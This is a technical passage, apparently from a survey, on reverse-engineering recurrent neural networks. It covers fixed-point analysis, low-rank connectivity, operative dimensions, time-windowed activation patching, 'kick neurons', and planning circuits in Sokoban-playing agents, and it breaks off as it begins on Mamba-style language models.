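Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, set out the standard method. For a network in state x with its input held constant, let F(x) be the velocity, meaning the direction and speed at which the state is about to move. The analysis then has five steps:

1. Run the trained network on its task and save a sample of the states it passes through.
2. From each saved state, search for a state where the network barely moves. The search minimises q(x) = ½|F(x)|², half the squared speed, which is zero only at a fixed point.
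3. Around each point, replace the network with a linear approximation. Its matrix, called the Jacobian, gives the change in velocity that follows from a small displacement in any direction.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of the Jacobian. A displacement shrinks along a direction with a negative eigenvalue, grows along one with a positive eigenvalue, and persists if the eigenvalue is close to zero. A pair of complex eigenvalues means that the state rotates, and their imaginary part gives the speed of rotation.
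5. Work out how the points together steer the activity.

If every displacement shrinks, the point is an attractor. A saddle attracts activity along some directions and repels it along others. We can find an attractor by running the network until its activity stops changing, but activity passes near a saddle and then moves away, so finding saddles requires the search in step 2.

Sussillo and Barak illustrate the method with a system of two variables:

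dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂

dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

The system has fixed points at (0, 0), (1, ½) and (−1, −½). At the origin the eigenvalues are 0.37 and −1.37, so the origin is a saddle, which activity approaches along one line and leaves along another. At the other two points both eigenvalues are −1, so both are attractors. A state that starts near the origin ends at one attractor or the other, depending on which side of the incoming line it starts on.

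The same arrangement appeared in a trained network of 1,000 tanh units with random recurrent connections, three inputs and three outputs. Each input occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse while ignoring the other two inputs. The network therefore needed eight memories, one for each combination of signs. Starting from 600 saved states, the search found 26 fixed points, including one attractor for each memory. Saddles with a single unstable direction lay between the attractors. Two other fixed points had four unstable directions and no obvious use.

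To check that the network used the saddles, Sussillo and Barak gradually increased the size of the pulse that triggers one transition between memories. Small pulses pushed the state towards a saddle, and then it fell back. Larger pulses brought it closer to the saddle, until it crossed to the new memory. This experiment causally tests part of the explanation, but that part is a place in activity space and involves all the units.

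A second network, with 200 units, had to produce a sine wave at whichever of 51 frequencies its input specified. Each input value gave the network a different fixed point with two unstable directions. The activity circled this point at some distance, yet the linear approximation there predicted a frequency close to the target.

A network can hold some memories without a true fixed point. A third network, with 100 units, had to output the average of the last two pulses, so it needed to remember two continuous values. It stored them on a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. The state drifted across the sheet over hundreds of seconds, but a trial lasted only about 30 seconds. Sussillo and Barak then replaced the whole network with a series of linear systems, using the one for the nearest slow point at each moment. This approximation was noticeably worse at moving the previous value into the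 older position (mean squared error 0.074) than at storing a new value (0.0067).

They acknowledged that their tasks were intentionally simple. The method also works less well when activity never comes near a fixed point. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained fully connected ReLU networks, mainly with 150 units, to imitate a system that jumps at random between a few hidden states. Without input, every network settled at a single fixed point, rather than having an attractor for each state as one might expect, and the linear approximation there explained little. Random input kept activity moving around a closed orbit, with slow stretches that corresponded to different outputs. To explain the jumps between these stretches, Torre and colleagues had to examine the connections, where they found a small set of "kick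 neurons" that started each jump, and they confirmed the role of these units by intervening on them.

*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) extends the analysis farther from the fixed points. It fits curved surfaces that touch the linear approximation at a fixed point and attract the surrounding activity. A nonlinear model with only a few variables then describes the motion on such a surface.

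### Selecting one input and ignoring another

*Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013) applied this approach to recordings from monkeys performing the context-dependent motion and colour task described earlier. An RNN trained on the same task reproduced the population's activity, and the RNN's dynamics were much easier to describe than the mixed responses of single neurons.

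In each context, the network has an approximate line attractor, a row of nearly stable points. The position along the line represents the evidence so far for one choice over the other, and it stays put when no new evidence arrives. A pulse of evidence pushes the state off the line, and the state then relaxes back to a different position. As *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* explains, the linear approximation gives the size of the shift as a dot product:

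shift along the line = s · i

Here i is the direction in which the pulse pushes the state, and s is the selection vector. Suppose a motion pulse pushes along (1, 0) and a colour pulse along (0, 1). With s = (1, 0), motion moves the choice by one unit and colour has no lasting effect. With s = (0, 1), the reverse is true. The colour signal can therefore enter the network at full strength in the motion context without influencing the decision. Mante and colleagues concluded that selecting the relevant input and accumulating it are two aspects of one process. If so, it would be a mistake to look for a separate filter and accumulator.

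The formula also allows a different solution, in which the context changes i and leaves s alone. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted two kinds of model to the monkeys' neural activity. In one, the recurrent dynamics changed between contexts, and in the other, the inputs changed slightly. The two performed equally well, so a good description of the flow doesn't necessarily identify the mechanism behind it.

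### Low-rank connectivity

Fixed points describe how the activity behaves, but they don't show which connections cause that behavior. In *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017) instead derived the dynamics from the weights. In their networks, W is the sum of a random matrix and a small number of outer products.

An outer product m nᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is mᵢ times nⱼ. If W consists of just one, then

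W h = m (n · h)

The vector n reads a single number from the hidden state, and m writes this number back to all the units. The recurrent drive therefore points along m for any hidden state.

Take three linear units with m = (1, 2, −1) and n = (½, ½, ½). The weight matrix is

W = [[0.5, 0.5, 0.5], [1, 1, 1], [−0.5, −0.5, −0.5]]

If the hidden state is (3, 0, 1), then n · h = 2, and the next state is 2m, or (2, 4, −2). For this new state, n · h is again ½(2 + 4 − 2) = 2, so the network stays there and stores the number 2. The network erases in one step any pattern for which n · h is zero, such as (1, −1, 0).

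The memory persists because n · m = 1. Deleting a unit removes that unit's contribution to this sum:

| Deleted unit | n · m | Effect on the stored number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Persists |
| Unit 1 | 0.5 | Halves at every step |
| Unit 2 | 0 | Disappears at the next step |
| Unit 3 | 1.5 | Grows by half at every step |

The network has one memory and one mechanism, and a single sum explains all four rows. Someone who saw only the lesions might instead conclude that unit 1 prevents forgetting, unit 2 stores the memory and unit 3 keeps it under control.

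A connectivity matrix that is the sum of R outer products reads R numbers from the network's activity and writes them back. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* uses this to show that activity without further input stays in a few dimensions when R is much smaller than the number of units. An external input adds its own direction, and a nonlinear activation function curves the space that the activity occupies. We can therefore describe a dense network with a few read and write vectors, without dividing its units into groups.

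Singular value decomposition expresses every matrix as a sum of rank-one terms, so low-rank theory simplifies a network only when a few of those terms largely determine its dynamics. The matrix's rank is a poor guide to whether they do. In *The impact of sparsity in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, Herbert and Ostojic (2022) randomly deleted connections from low-rank matrices, which makes them full-rank. Most of the resulting eigenvalues formed a continuous cloud, but a few lay outside it, much as happens when a random matrix is added to a low-rank one.

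A count of the dominant modes, called the effective rank, can be more informative. *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) analyses networks in which the number of dimensions that activity occupies depends only on the effective rank and the variance of the weights. Structure in the weights can change this number greatly without a visible effect on the activity of single units.

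### Populations that change the flow

Units can still matter as groups. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* explains that a low-rank network's rank determines how many numbers it can manipulate, while its number of populations limits what it can compute with those numbers. A population is a group of units whose entries in m, n and the input vectors follow the same statistical pattern. In a network with a single population, the units differ only randomly.

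In *The role of population structure in computations through neural dynamics*, Dubreuil, Valente and colleagues (2022) tested when a network needs more than one population. Networks with fully random population structure could perform various tasks if the researchers increased the number of dimensions. But tasks with flexible input-output mappings, in which the same input calls for different responses at different times, required distinct populations.

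The populations provide flexibility because each has its own gain, whereas all the units in the multi-task model of Marschall and colleagues share a single gain. Suppose motion signals pass mainly through one population and colour signals through another. In the motion context, a context signal could push the colour population to where its response is nearly flat, reducing its gain from 1 to 0.1. A colour pulse would then have a tenth of its former effect, even though the weights are the same.

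In the selection formula, such a network changes the effective input. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* reports that rank-one networks trained on the task do not change their selection vector between contexts.

Populations divide the network's units into parts, but these parts are not modules for separate tasks. They adjust a flow that the whole network produces, so a complete description has to include the flow. For flexible tasks, it also has to include the populations.

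### Strong connections and useful connections

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic chose the structure of their networks in advance. Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, asked whether ordinary trained networks also have a simple underlying structure. They trained 20 networks of 100 tanh units on a context-dependent choice task, and another 20 to generate sine waves. Nothing restricted the recurrent matrix, and it remained high-dimensional throughout training, but fewer than ten directions accounted for over 95 per cent of the variance in the networks' activity.

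Krause and colleagues first rebuilt the recurrent matrix from its strongest connectivity modes. In an example network for the choice task, they needed 88 of the 100 modes to restore performance, defined as an error at most four times the original. Adding modes didn't always help. With 60 modes, the network handled one pair of conditions correctly, but adding the 61st slightly changed the flow in the region where trials begin, and the network made the same choice in both conditions.

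A mode's strength alone is a misleading measure of its effect, because the mode contributes its strength (its singular value) multiplied by the activity along its input direction. A mode with strength 3 and an input activity of 0.01 contributes 0.03, while a mode with strength 0.5 and an input activity of 1 contributes 0.5. When activity occupies few directions, many strong modes may contribute almost nothing.

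Krause and colleagues therefore rank directions by their effect on the flow. At a given state, they remove a direction from the output of W and measure how far the network's next state moves. The direction with the greatest effect is the direction of the recurrent drive at that state. They repeat this for over 100 states along the network's average trajectories, then extract the main directions from the whole collection and call these the operative dimensions. A similar procedure finds the directions that W needs to read from.

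| Task | Strongest modes needed, in one example network | Operative output directions needed | Operative input directions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent choice | 88 | 15 | 27 |
| Sine waves | 86 | 29 | 41 |

Most of the structure in these matrices was therefore irrelevant to the task. Krause and colleagues increased the number of sine waves from one to five and showed that more complex tasks needed more operative dimensions.

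The method also revealed some separation within the weights. Operative dimensions computed from the two contexts of the choice task were only weakly aligned, and a network rebuilt from the dimensions for one context performed poorly in the other. Dimensions for the two choices overlapped much more, and those for one choice worked fairly well for the other. So the network used different parts of its weight space to accumulate motion and colour, but largely the same part to move towards either choice. Krause and colleagues found no such structure when they examined individual units or the weight matrix directly.

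These results depend on how the states are sampled. Operative dimensions computed from random points in activity space restored much less of the performance, as did those computed from too few points along the trajectories. The dimensions are designed to reproduce the flow only at the sampled states, so a connection that matters only for unfamiliar inputs may look irrelevant.

### Agents that track their position

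*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (Hawes and Nolan, 2026) uses a harder task to test what a low-dimensional account leaves out. An agent moves along a track 200 units long and earns a reward if it stops between positions 95 and 105. At each step it chooses to stop or go, and if it goes, its speed is random. On half the trials, a signal marks the reward zone. On the other half, the agent must track its position by adding up its speeds, which is called path integration, and small errors accumulate as it does so.

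Hawes and Nolan used reinforcement learning to train 162 models, three for each of 54 combinations of settings. About half learned the task, and the cross-model analyses cover 92 of them. Most of the detailed results come from one representative agent. It has 512 ReLU units with an unrestricted recurrent matrix, followed by four feed-forward layers that lead to the choice between stop and go.

The agent's activity looked simple in its first two principal components, where it traced a loop on which each point corresponded to a position on the track. A fixed-point analysis showed that, while the agent moved, an attractor lay just ahead of its current position on the loop and pulled the activity forwards. When the agent stopped without a reward, a line attractor held the position in place.

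Hawes and Nolan tested whether the agent used this loop by clamping parts of its activity. At each step they converted the hidden state into principal components, fixed some of them, converted the result back and let the agent continue. When they held the first two components at values for a position far from the reward, the agent never stopped. When they held them at values for a position just before or inside the reward zone, it stopped all along the track. The clamp also affected trials with the signal, so the signal did not simply override the agent's own estimate of its position.

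The first two components thus carry the position estimate and steer the behaviour, but the agent needs more to perform well. With four components it could track its position, though it stopped less accurately. It needed 15 to earn more than 99 per cent of the reward, and more than 35 when Hawes and Nolan halved or doubled the speeds.

The variance of a component also did not indicate how much the agent depended on it. The sixth component accounted for only 4.1 per cent of the variance, yet clamping it at its average cut reward on unmarked trials by 93 per cent. Unfamiliar network states apparently did not cause this drop, because the activity stayed on its usual loop and single units stayed within their usual range. By contrast, increasing all the recurrent weights by 10 per cent drove the activity far off the loop. Hawes and Nolan could still read the position accurately from the activity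 while the sixth component was clamped, so the component must matter for some step between encoding the position and stopping at the right place.

The third component carried information about speed, and it mattered only when the speeds differed from those in training. A researcher who tested the agent only under training conditions could reasonably have dismissed it. Conversely, *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* notes that activity can vary for reasons unrelated to the current behaviour, such as other ongoing computations or the need to keep the dynamics stable.

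A unit's weight in the leading components was no better a guide to its effect on behaviour. Hawes and Nolan silenced each unit's recurrent output in turn and measured how far the most likely stopping place moved. They could shift the agent's behaviour predictably with fewer than 2 per cent of its units when they chose those with the largest effects, but needed more when they chose units by their weight in the components. Units with similar activity could have very different effects.

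### Weak modes that correct errors

Hawes and Nolan then split the recurrent matrix into its 512 connectivity modes. The first two singular values were on average 5.2 times the mean of the rest, and these two modes generated most of the loop. The other 510 modes were each weak, but together they made up about nine tenths of the matrix's total squared weight.

At the training speeds, the agent earned over 75 per cent of the reward with only the first five modes, although it kept stopping too often after the reward zone. It needed at least 224 modes to earn over 99 per cent. Limiting the modes hurt performance more at new speeds. At half speed, an agent with 128 modes earned nothing on unmarked trials but still did well when the signal was available. At double speed, the agent needed more than 128 modes to make its first stop in the right place.

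To find out what the weak modes contributed, Hawes and Nolan moved the agent at a constant speed and changed the speed for a single step. The activity in the first two modes overshot or undershot the correct position, and one step later the full network had corrected the error. When they removed all but the first two modes just before the correction, the error remained, and its size and direction depended on the speed and the position on the track. Keeping four modes reduced the error, but it took more than 224 modes to match the full network.

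They also cut connections between modes by rewriting W in coordinates where each axis is the output direction of one mode. The table gives reward on unmarked trials at half speed:

| Connection removed | Result |
|---|---|
| Feedback from mode 1 or mode 2 to itself | No reward |
| Feedback from a mode to itself, for the fourth and later modes | No effect |
| Inputs from later modes to mode 1 or mode 2 | Reward soon falls to zero as more inputs go |
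| Inputs to later modes | Over 99% of reward remains |

The leading modes therefore maintain the position estimate, and the later modes correct it. This is another case of one-way dependence. The later modes need an estimate to correct, but the leading modes still work approximately without those corrections under familiar conditions.

The pattern also appeared in two dimensions. Hawes and Nolan trained an agent to find a reward in a maze, using the same 512-unit architecture except that the recurrent layer had no bias term. The first two principal components explained 66 per cent of the variance. With 64 modes, the agent earned the maximum reward but took less efficient routes, and its position was harder to read from the activity. After a one-step change in speed, the error in mode 1 stayed below 0.2 activity units in the full network but exceeded 1.0 when only two modes remained.

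### How many parts the correction has

The clamping results suggest that the agent's mechanism has far fewer than 224 parts. When Hawes and Nolan clamped all but the first 15 components, the recurrent weights received activity from only those 15 directions, plus a constant. The recurrent drive could therefore vary in at most 15 independent ways, but the agent still earned over 99 per cent of the reward at the training speeds.

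This is the same discrepancy that Krause and colleagues found between connectivity modes and operative dimensions. If a direction that the agent needs is spread over hundreds of modes, each mode cut from the weight matrix removes a little of that direction. The agent needs far more of the matrix than the first two modes, but the exact number depends as much on how the matrix is divided as on the agent. Counting the agent's operative dimensions, with states sampled at both familiar and new speeds, would give a better measure.

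Truncation after training also shows only what this agent depends on. An agent whose recurrent matrix had a low rank from the start of training might need less of this structure. Hawes and Nolan say it is unclear why reinforcement learning produces both low-rank and high-rank structure.

Their division into a core and a correction still helps explain the agent, because it predicts when the agent will fail and in which direction. But it doesn't divide the network's units or connections. Every weight is a sum of contributions from all 512 modes, and the same units and connections carry both functions, so no one could remove the correction by deleting a group of units or find it by following the largest weights.

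The core can also be described much more clearly than the correction. The first two modes represent position. The later ones carry varying mixtures of speed and position, and from the fourth mode onwards none needs its own feedback. Hawes and Nolan can explain what these later modes do together, but not what each one contributes.

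## Interventions that follow a circuit through time

Hawes and Nolan found out what the weak modes contribute by removing them only just before the agent corrected an error. Most of the lesions described earlier lasted for a whole trial, so they could not show when a unit matters.

### One set of weights, many effective networks

An example network has two ReLU units, a memory unit M and a gate unit G. M connects to itself and to G, each with weight 1. An input of 0.7 reaches M at step 1, and M holds it from then on. G also receives a control input, which is −10 for the first nine steps and 0 at step 10. The network's output is G's activity at step 10, which is 0.7.

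A wiring diagram of this network has an arrow of strength 1 from M to G. But a small change to M affects G only at the last step, because the control input keeps G at zero for the first nine steps.

The Jacobian, used earlier to linearise a network around a fixed point, captures this difference when we calculate it at every step. The influence of unit j on unit i is then:

J_ij(t) = φ′(a_i(t+1)) W_ij

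Here a_i(t+1) is the total input to unit i at the next step, and φ′ is the slope of the activation function at that value. W stays the same, but the slope changes with the network's state. A ReLU unit has a slope of 1 when its total input is positive and 0 when it is negative, so each step's Jacobian is W with the rows of inactive units set to zero. Neuroscientists call these state-dependent influences effective connectivity.

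One could average the diagrams for individual steps into a single diagram. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026), which fits models to the activity of a simulated zebrafish, sets the external inputs to zero and averages the Jacobian over 11 states. This is a reasonable way to recover fixed wiring, because the result doesn't depend on a single state in which some units are saturated. In the two-unit example, this method would give the arrow from M to G its full strength of 1, while averaging over the ten steps of the actual run would give 0.1. We can't tell from either number that the connection is absent for nine steps and fully effective at the tenth.

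Similarly, permanently cutting connections can reveal the route information takes through a network, but not when each part of that route is in use. *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration* prunes the connections between groups of units in a network that tracks its position. Velocity information first reaches band cells, whose activity forms stripes across the environment. The band cells then work with grid cells, whose activity forms a regular lattice, to update the position.

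### Patching within a time window

Activation patching, which interpretability researchers use on language models, replaces part of a network's activity in one run with the corresponding activity from another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes two ways to do this. Noising inserts activity from a corrupted input into a run on a clean input, and a drop in performance indicates that the patched component is necessary. Denoising inserts clean activity into a corrupted run, and a recovery in performance indicates that the component is sufficient.

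In an RNN, the researcher also has to choose the time steps. Suppose a second run of the two-unit network starts with an input of 0.2 instead of 0.7. If we copy activity from the second run into the first, the output depends on the unit and the window:

| Steps patched | Output after patching M | Output after patching G |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 4–6 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 7–9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

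M carries the value until step 9, and G carries it at step 10. Patching either unit for the whole run would give an output of 0.2, so we could not tell their roles apart.

A full analysis of a trained network might go as follows:

1. Choose two inputs that differ in one respect and require different outputs. Events such as pulses should occur at the same steps in both.
2. Run the network on each input and save the hidden state at every step.
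3. Rerun the first input. Within a chosen window, overwrite one unit, or a group of units, with its saved activity from the second run. Let the network compute everything else as usual.
4. Measure how far the later output moves towards that of the second run. A score of 0 means that it didn't move, and a score of 1 means that it moved all the way.
5. Repeat this for other units and windows to obtain a map of which units matter at which times.
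6. Calculate the Jacobian at each step of the unpatched run, and use it to estimate the direct influences between the units that matter.
7. Run the resulting circuit with the rest of the network held constant, and check whether it still does the task.

The replacement values in step 3 affect the result. According to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), some researchers insert zeros and others insert a unit's average activity, but critics argue that both can put a network into states it would never reach on its own. Activity from another run is realistic for the patched unit, but it may be unusual in combination with the rest of the hidden state, and in an RNN that mismatch feeds back into every later step.

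A unit can also seem more important when the intervention lasts longer, even though its role is the same. Suppose two linear units share a memory, and at each step each unit's activity becomes the average of the two. Both start at 1. If we set the first unit to zero for one step, both settle at 0.5, so half the memory survives. If we hold it at zero for three steps, only an eighth survives.

Noising can also miss units that matter. According to *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), this tends to happen when a network has redundancy, since another component can supply what the patch removed. In an RNN, the backup may come from a later time step. For example, if a stimulus stays on after the patching window ends, the network can store it again.

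The Jacobian requires no reruns of the network, but it describes only direct effects over one step. To follow an influence further, we multiply the Jacobians of successive steps. In the two-unit network, this correctly gives M at step 1 an influence of 1 on G at step 10. The calculation also assumes that changes are small. A ReLU unit whose total input is −0.1 has a slope of zero, so the Jacobian shows no influence on it. Yet an extra input of 0.5 would raise its activity to 0.4. It is worth using patching as well, because it makes large changes and doesn't rely on this approximation.

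### Memory, switching and context

*Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, uses windowed interventions to find the units that matter for a task, and linearises the network along its run to see how the effective connections between those units change.

The first tests of the method used two synthetic tasks with known mechanisms. One used a ring attractor network, in which a bump of activity can stay in place, travel around the ring or jump to a new position. The method recovered the units responsible for each behavior. In the other task, the network had to infer the current state of a hidden Markov model, a process that jumps at random between hidden states and whose output probabilities depend on the current state. A decoder could read the hidden state from the discovered circuits as accurately as from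 the full network, and the circuits were robust to added noise.

This agreement in decoding is the work's measure of faithfulness. It is weaker than a test of behaviour because a network may barely use information that a decoder can read, as in the Mante networks.

The main demonstration used a context-dependent version of the flip-flop task, in which a network has to remember the latest pulse. The networks obeyed Dale's law, a rule of thumb from biology that each neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them, so each column of the recurrent weight matrix has only one sign. The rule doesn't limit the number of nonzero weights, so it doesn't by itself make the recurrence sparse.

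The analysis identified distinct circuits for maintaining a memory, switching between memories and controlling the effect of context. Recurrent excitation dominated the memory circuits, while the switching circuits brought in inhibitory units at each transition. When the context changed, the memory circuit remained stable and a separate gating circuit reorganised its effective connections. Averaging over the whole trial would have hidden this difference in timing.

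Dale's law may have encouraged some of this specialisation. A memory needs self-reinforcing feedback, which excitatory units can provide directly. But two inhibitory units can also form a self-reinforcing loop by suppressing each other, so Dale's law did not force the networks to use excitation for memory. Training the same networks without Dale's law would show how much of the specialisation depends on it.

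If gating and memory depend on separate circuits, silencing those circuits at different times should have different effects. Silencing the gating units during a change of context should disrupt the change without erasing the stored memory, while silencing the memory units between pulses should erase the memory even if the context stays the same. This would be better evidence of separate circuits than lists of the units with the largest effects, because a single mechanism whose units are active at different moments can also produce separate lists.

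*MechInterp for Recurrent Computation*, a 2026 version of the work that appeared at the machine learning conference ICML, reports that the method recovers known circuits with high precision and is more robust than selecting units by correlation. It also applies the method to RNNs with anatomical constraints, trained on the Allen Institute's Visual Behavior dataset. Interventions on these networks showed that VIP cells, a class of inhibitory neuron, take part in processing unexpected stimuli and have causal effects at specific times that static analyses miss. Because the anatomical constraints divide the units into cell types before training, this result is weak evidence about whether an unconstrained network would form such parts.

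### Kick neurons

Torre and colleagues studied fully connected, 150-unit networks with no such constraints. Each network received 100 random numbers per time step and had to turn them into outputs resembling those of a hidden Markov model. In the simplest case, the model had two states, with a 5 per cent chance of switching at each step. One state almost always produced the first of three outputs, and the other the third.

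In the two-state network, six kick neurons, three for each direction of travel, start the jumps between the slow stretches of the orbit described earlier. Two larger groups, comprising about 70 units, accumulate the noise. Torre and colleagues traced the mechanism through the signs of the weights:

- The three kick neurons in each group excite each other and inhibit the other three.
- Each noise-accumulating population excites itself and inhibits the other population.
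- Each population also excites one group of kick neurons and inhibits the other.

While the network remains in a slow region, the kick neurons for the next jump receive strongly negative input and stay silent. As noise builds up, their total input approaches zero, and a small fluctuation can switch them on. Their mutual excitation carries the network into the next slow region. When Torre and colleagues restarted the network from a slow region with new noise, its paths diverged, but new noise made little difference when they restarted it during a jump.

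To test this account, they ran the network for 60 steps from the same starting states with the same noise, changing one part at a time. Silencing the kick neurons or removing the noise that reached the corresponding population trapped the network's activity in its current slow region. Doubling the kick neurons' output, or the noise drive from that population, made the network's activity overshoot the next region. Similar changes to units outside the noise-accumulating populations left the switching intact.

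These interventions support a causal chain from noise to the populations and then to the kick neurons. They are stronger evidence than a lesion alone, because strengthening the same parts had the opposite effect to removing them. However, each change lasted for the whole run, so the evidence about timing comes from observing the units rather than from intervening at particular times. If this account is correct, silencing the kick neurons while they wait for the next jump should change nothing until their total input becomes positive, since their activity is already zero.

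The circuit also shows why linearisation can fail. The radius of the orbits grows in proportion to the variance of the noise, but in a linear approximation, positive and negative noise cancel out on average and cause no consistent shift in activity. Torre and colleagues therefore estimated a second-order effect, which depends on the square of each disturbance. The kick neurons were among the units with the largest estimated effects. The estimate is approximate because ReLU has no second derivative at the point where it bends.

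The kick neurons are easy to identify, but the whole circuit includes a large part of the network and relies on feedback throughout. The circuit consists of specialised units with a clear causal role, but its two halves could not operate independently because each inhibits the other.

In networks that imitated a model with three fully connected states, activity contained three orbits, one for each pair of states, and each orbit had its own version of the circuit. Torre and colleagues kept the same groups of kick neurons across the three orbits but had to identify the noise-accumulating populations again for each. The kick neurons are therefore a reusable part made up of the same units in every orbit, while the noise-accumulating populations may overlap.

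The experiments used 144 networks trained on chains of two to five states and six more trained on other arrangements. Runs that did not converge were discarded. The target models were all fairly simple, with symmetric transitions and only two or three kinds of output. The mechanism also depends on random input, and a task that requires precise memory might not produce a similar one.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

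The most detailed account of a larger recurrent agent describes the DRC agents that play Sokoban. A wrong push in this puzzle can make a level impossible to solve, so looking ahead helps. The agents have three layers of convolutional LSTM units and update each layer three times before every move. These updates are called ticks.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in an agent that plays on an 8×8 board with four boxes. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a network's activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it, if at all. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square.

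Both probes worked well using only the 32 numbers that a layer stores at the square itself. Adding the eight surrounding squares helped very little, so the agent stores this information locally. The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The predictions improved when Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, which gave it 15 extra ticks. During those ticks, parts of the plan grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets.

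To find out whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues edited them. They designed levels with a short route and a long route, either for the agent or for a box. The agent normally takes the short one. At each square on the short route, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the agent's activity. They also added a direction that pointed towards the long route, but only until the agent made the corresponding move, so this part of the intervention had a time window. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route:

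| Layer changed | Agent's route | Agent's route, random probes | Box's route | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure is an average over five probes on 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. The random probes changed the agent's route surprisingly often. Their standard deviations were between 33 and 38 percentage points, so some random directions must have worked quite well, perhaps because any large disturbance on the short route makes the agent avoid it. The box result in the third layer is more convincing, since random probes almost never produced it.

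*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* objects that most of these simple levels do not require long-term planning. It tests its own probes on hard levels that an agent cannot solve greedily.

### How the agent builds a plan

A probe can reveal that a plan exists without explaining how the network makes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a DRC agent's activity and then its weights. They examined all 96 channels, 32 in each layer. A channel stores one number for each square. In 59 of the channels, which they call path channels, high activity at a square means that a box or the agent will move from there in a particular direction. They could read the plan directly from these channels without training a probe.

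Their lesion removed what a channel carried from one step to the next. They set the channel's previous value to zero and then recomputed its activity from the current observation, so the channel still worked but lost its memory:

| Channels affected | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| All 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The second row compares equal numbers of channels, since lesioning more channels should do more damage. In that comparison, removing memory from path channels did about four times as much harm as removing it from other channels. The other channels also contributed, so the lesions don't fully separate the two groups' roles.

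Taufeeque and colleagues then edited channels to make the agent take a different action, using 10,000 moves. Editing the box-movement channels succeeded 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for probes. Success rates were lower for agent movement, at 53.2 per cent for channels and 20.7 per cent for probes, partly because the agent-movement channels have no effect while the agent is pushing a box. The researchers think probes do worse because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Editing the channels that collect the next action for the final layers succeeded 99.7 per cent of the time.

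The convolutional filters between the path channels explain how the plan develops. First, filters that take the board as input activate squares next to boxes, targets and the agent. "Plan extension kernels" then lengthen each path by activating the next square in the same direction, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Weaker filters add turns. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which the same kernels pass back along the path until they erase the path, allowing an alternative to form.

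If two routes remain, the channels for different directions inhibit each other at each square, and only the stronger one stays active. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level with two equally good routes. When they set the filters between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

Some of the agent's computation exists only in its timing. Its path channels do not represent a route's length, but it usually takes the shorter route because the kernels extend all routes at a similar rate and the shorter one connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this timing to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. The agent also has separate channels for moves within about ten steps and for later ones. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second move and passes it to a short-term channel after the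 first box has left the square.

Taufeeque and colleagues could also predict the effect of changing the weights. Multiplying the plan extension kernels by 1.4 helped the agent sustain longer paths and solve a 40×40 level, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards. They analyzed one trained network in detail and found the same kinds of kernels and competition in four others. They describe the work as partial reverse engineering, and 21 of the 96 channels have no label.

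### The role of convolution

Much of this clarity comes from the agent's architecture. On a 10×10 board, one layer has 3,200 hidden values. A dense recurrent matrix between them would have 10.24 million weights, whereas one set of 3×3 filters between 32 channels has 9,216 and applies them at every square. If we understand what a filter does at one square, we therefore know what it does nearly everywhere on the board. We can also identify the square a hidden value concerns from its position, and a filter's shape can directly represent a move to the next square.

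A dense RNN has none of these advantages. Its units have no built-in positions, and a rule learned for one square could use completely different weights at another. The Sokoban agents are legible because their recurrence is local and shared, so we cannot assume dense networks are equally legible without further evidence.

Within a single square, where the filters mix all the channels, the agent resembles a small dense network. Many channels still have a clear meaning, which is somewhat encouraging. But 29 of the path channels combine two or more directions, and the unlabelled channels take part in the same feedback.

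## Features and circuits in recurrent language models

Like the Sokoban agents, recurrent language models have restricted forms of recurrence, so a clear circuit in one may also result more from the architecture than from training.

Researchers studied recurrent language networks long before the current designs existed. As Barez et al. recount, Elman used principal component analysis in 1991 to follow a simple RNN's hidden state through a sentence. In 2015 and 2016, Karpathy et al. and Li et al. found single units that tracked quotation marks, line length, brackets and negation. They inspected the units by hand and reported qualitative findings.

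### How Mamba and its relatives update their state

Mamba-type models update a state each time they read a token, which is a word or a piece of one. When the transition is diagonal, a layer's update is

s(t) = a(t) ⊙ s(t−1) + w(t)

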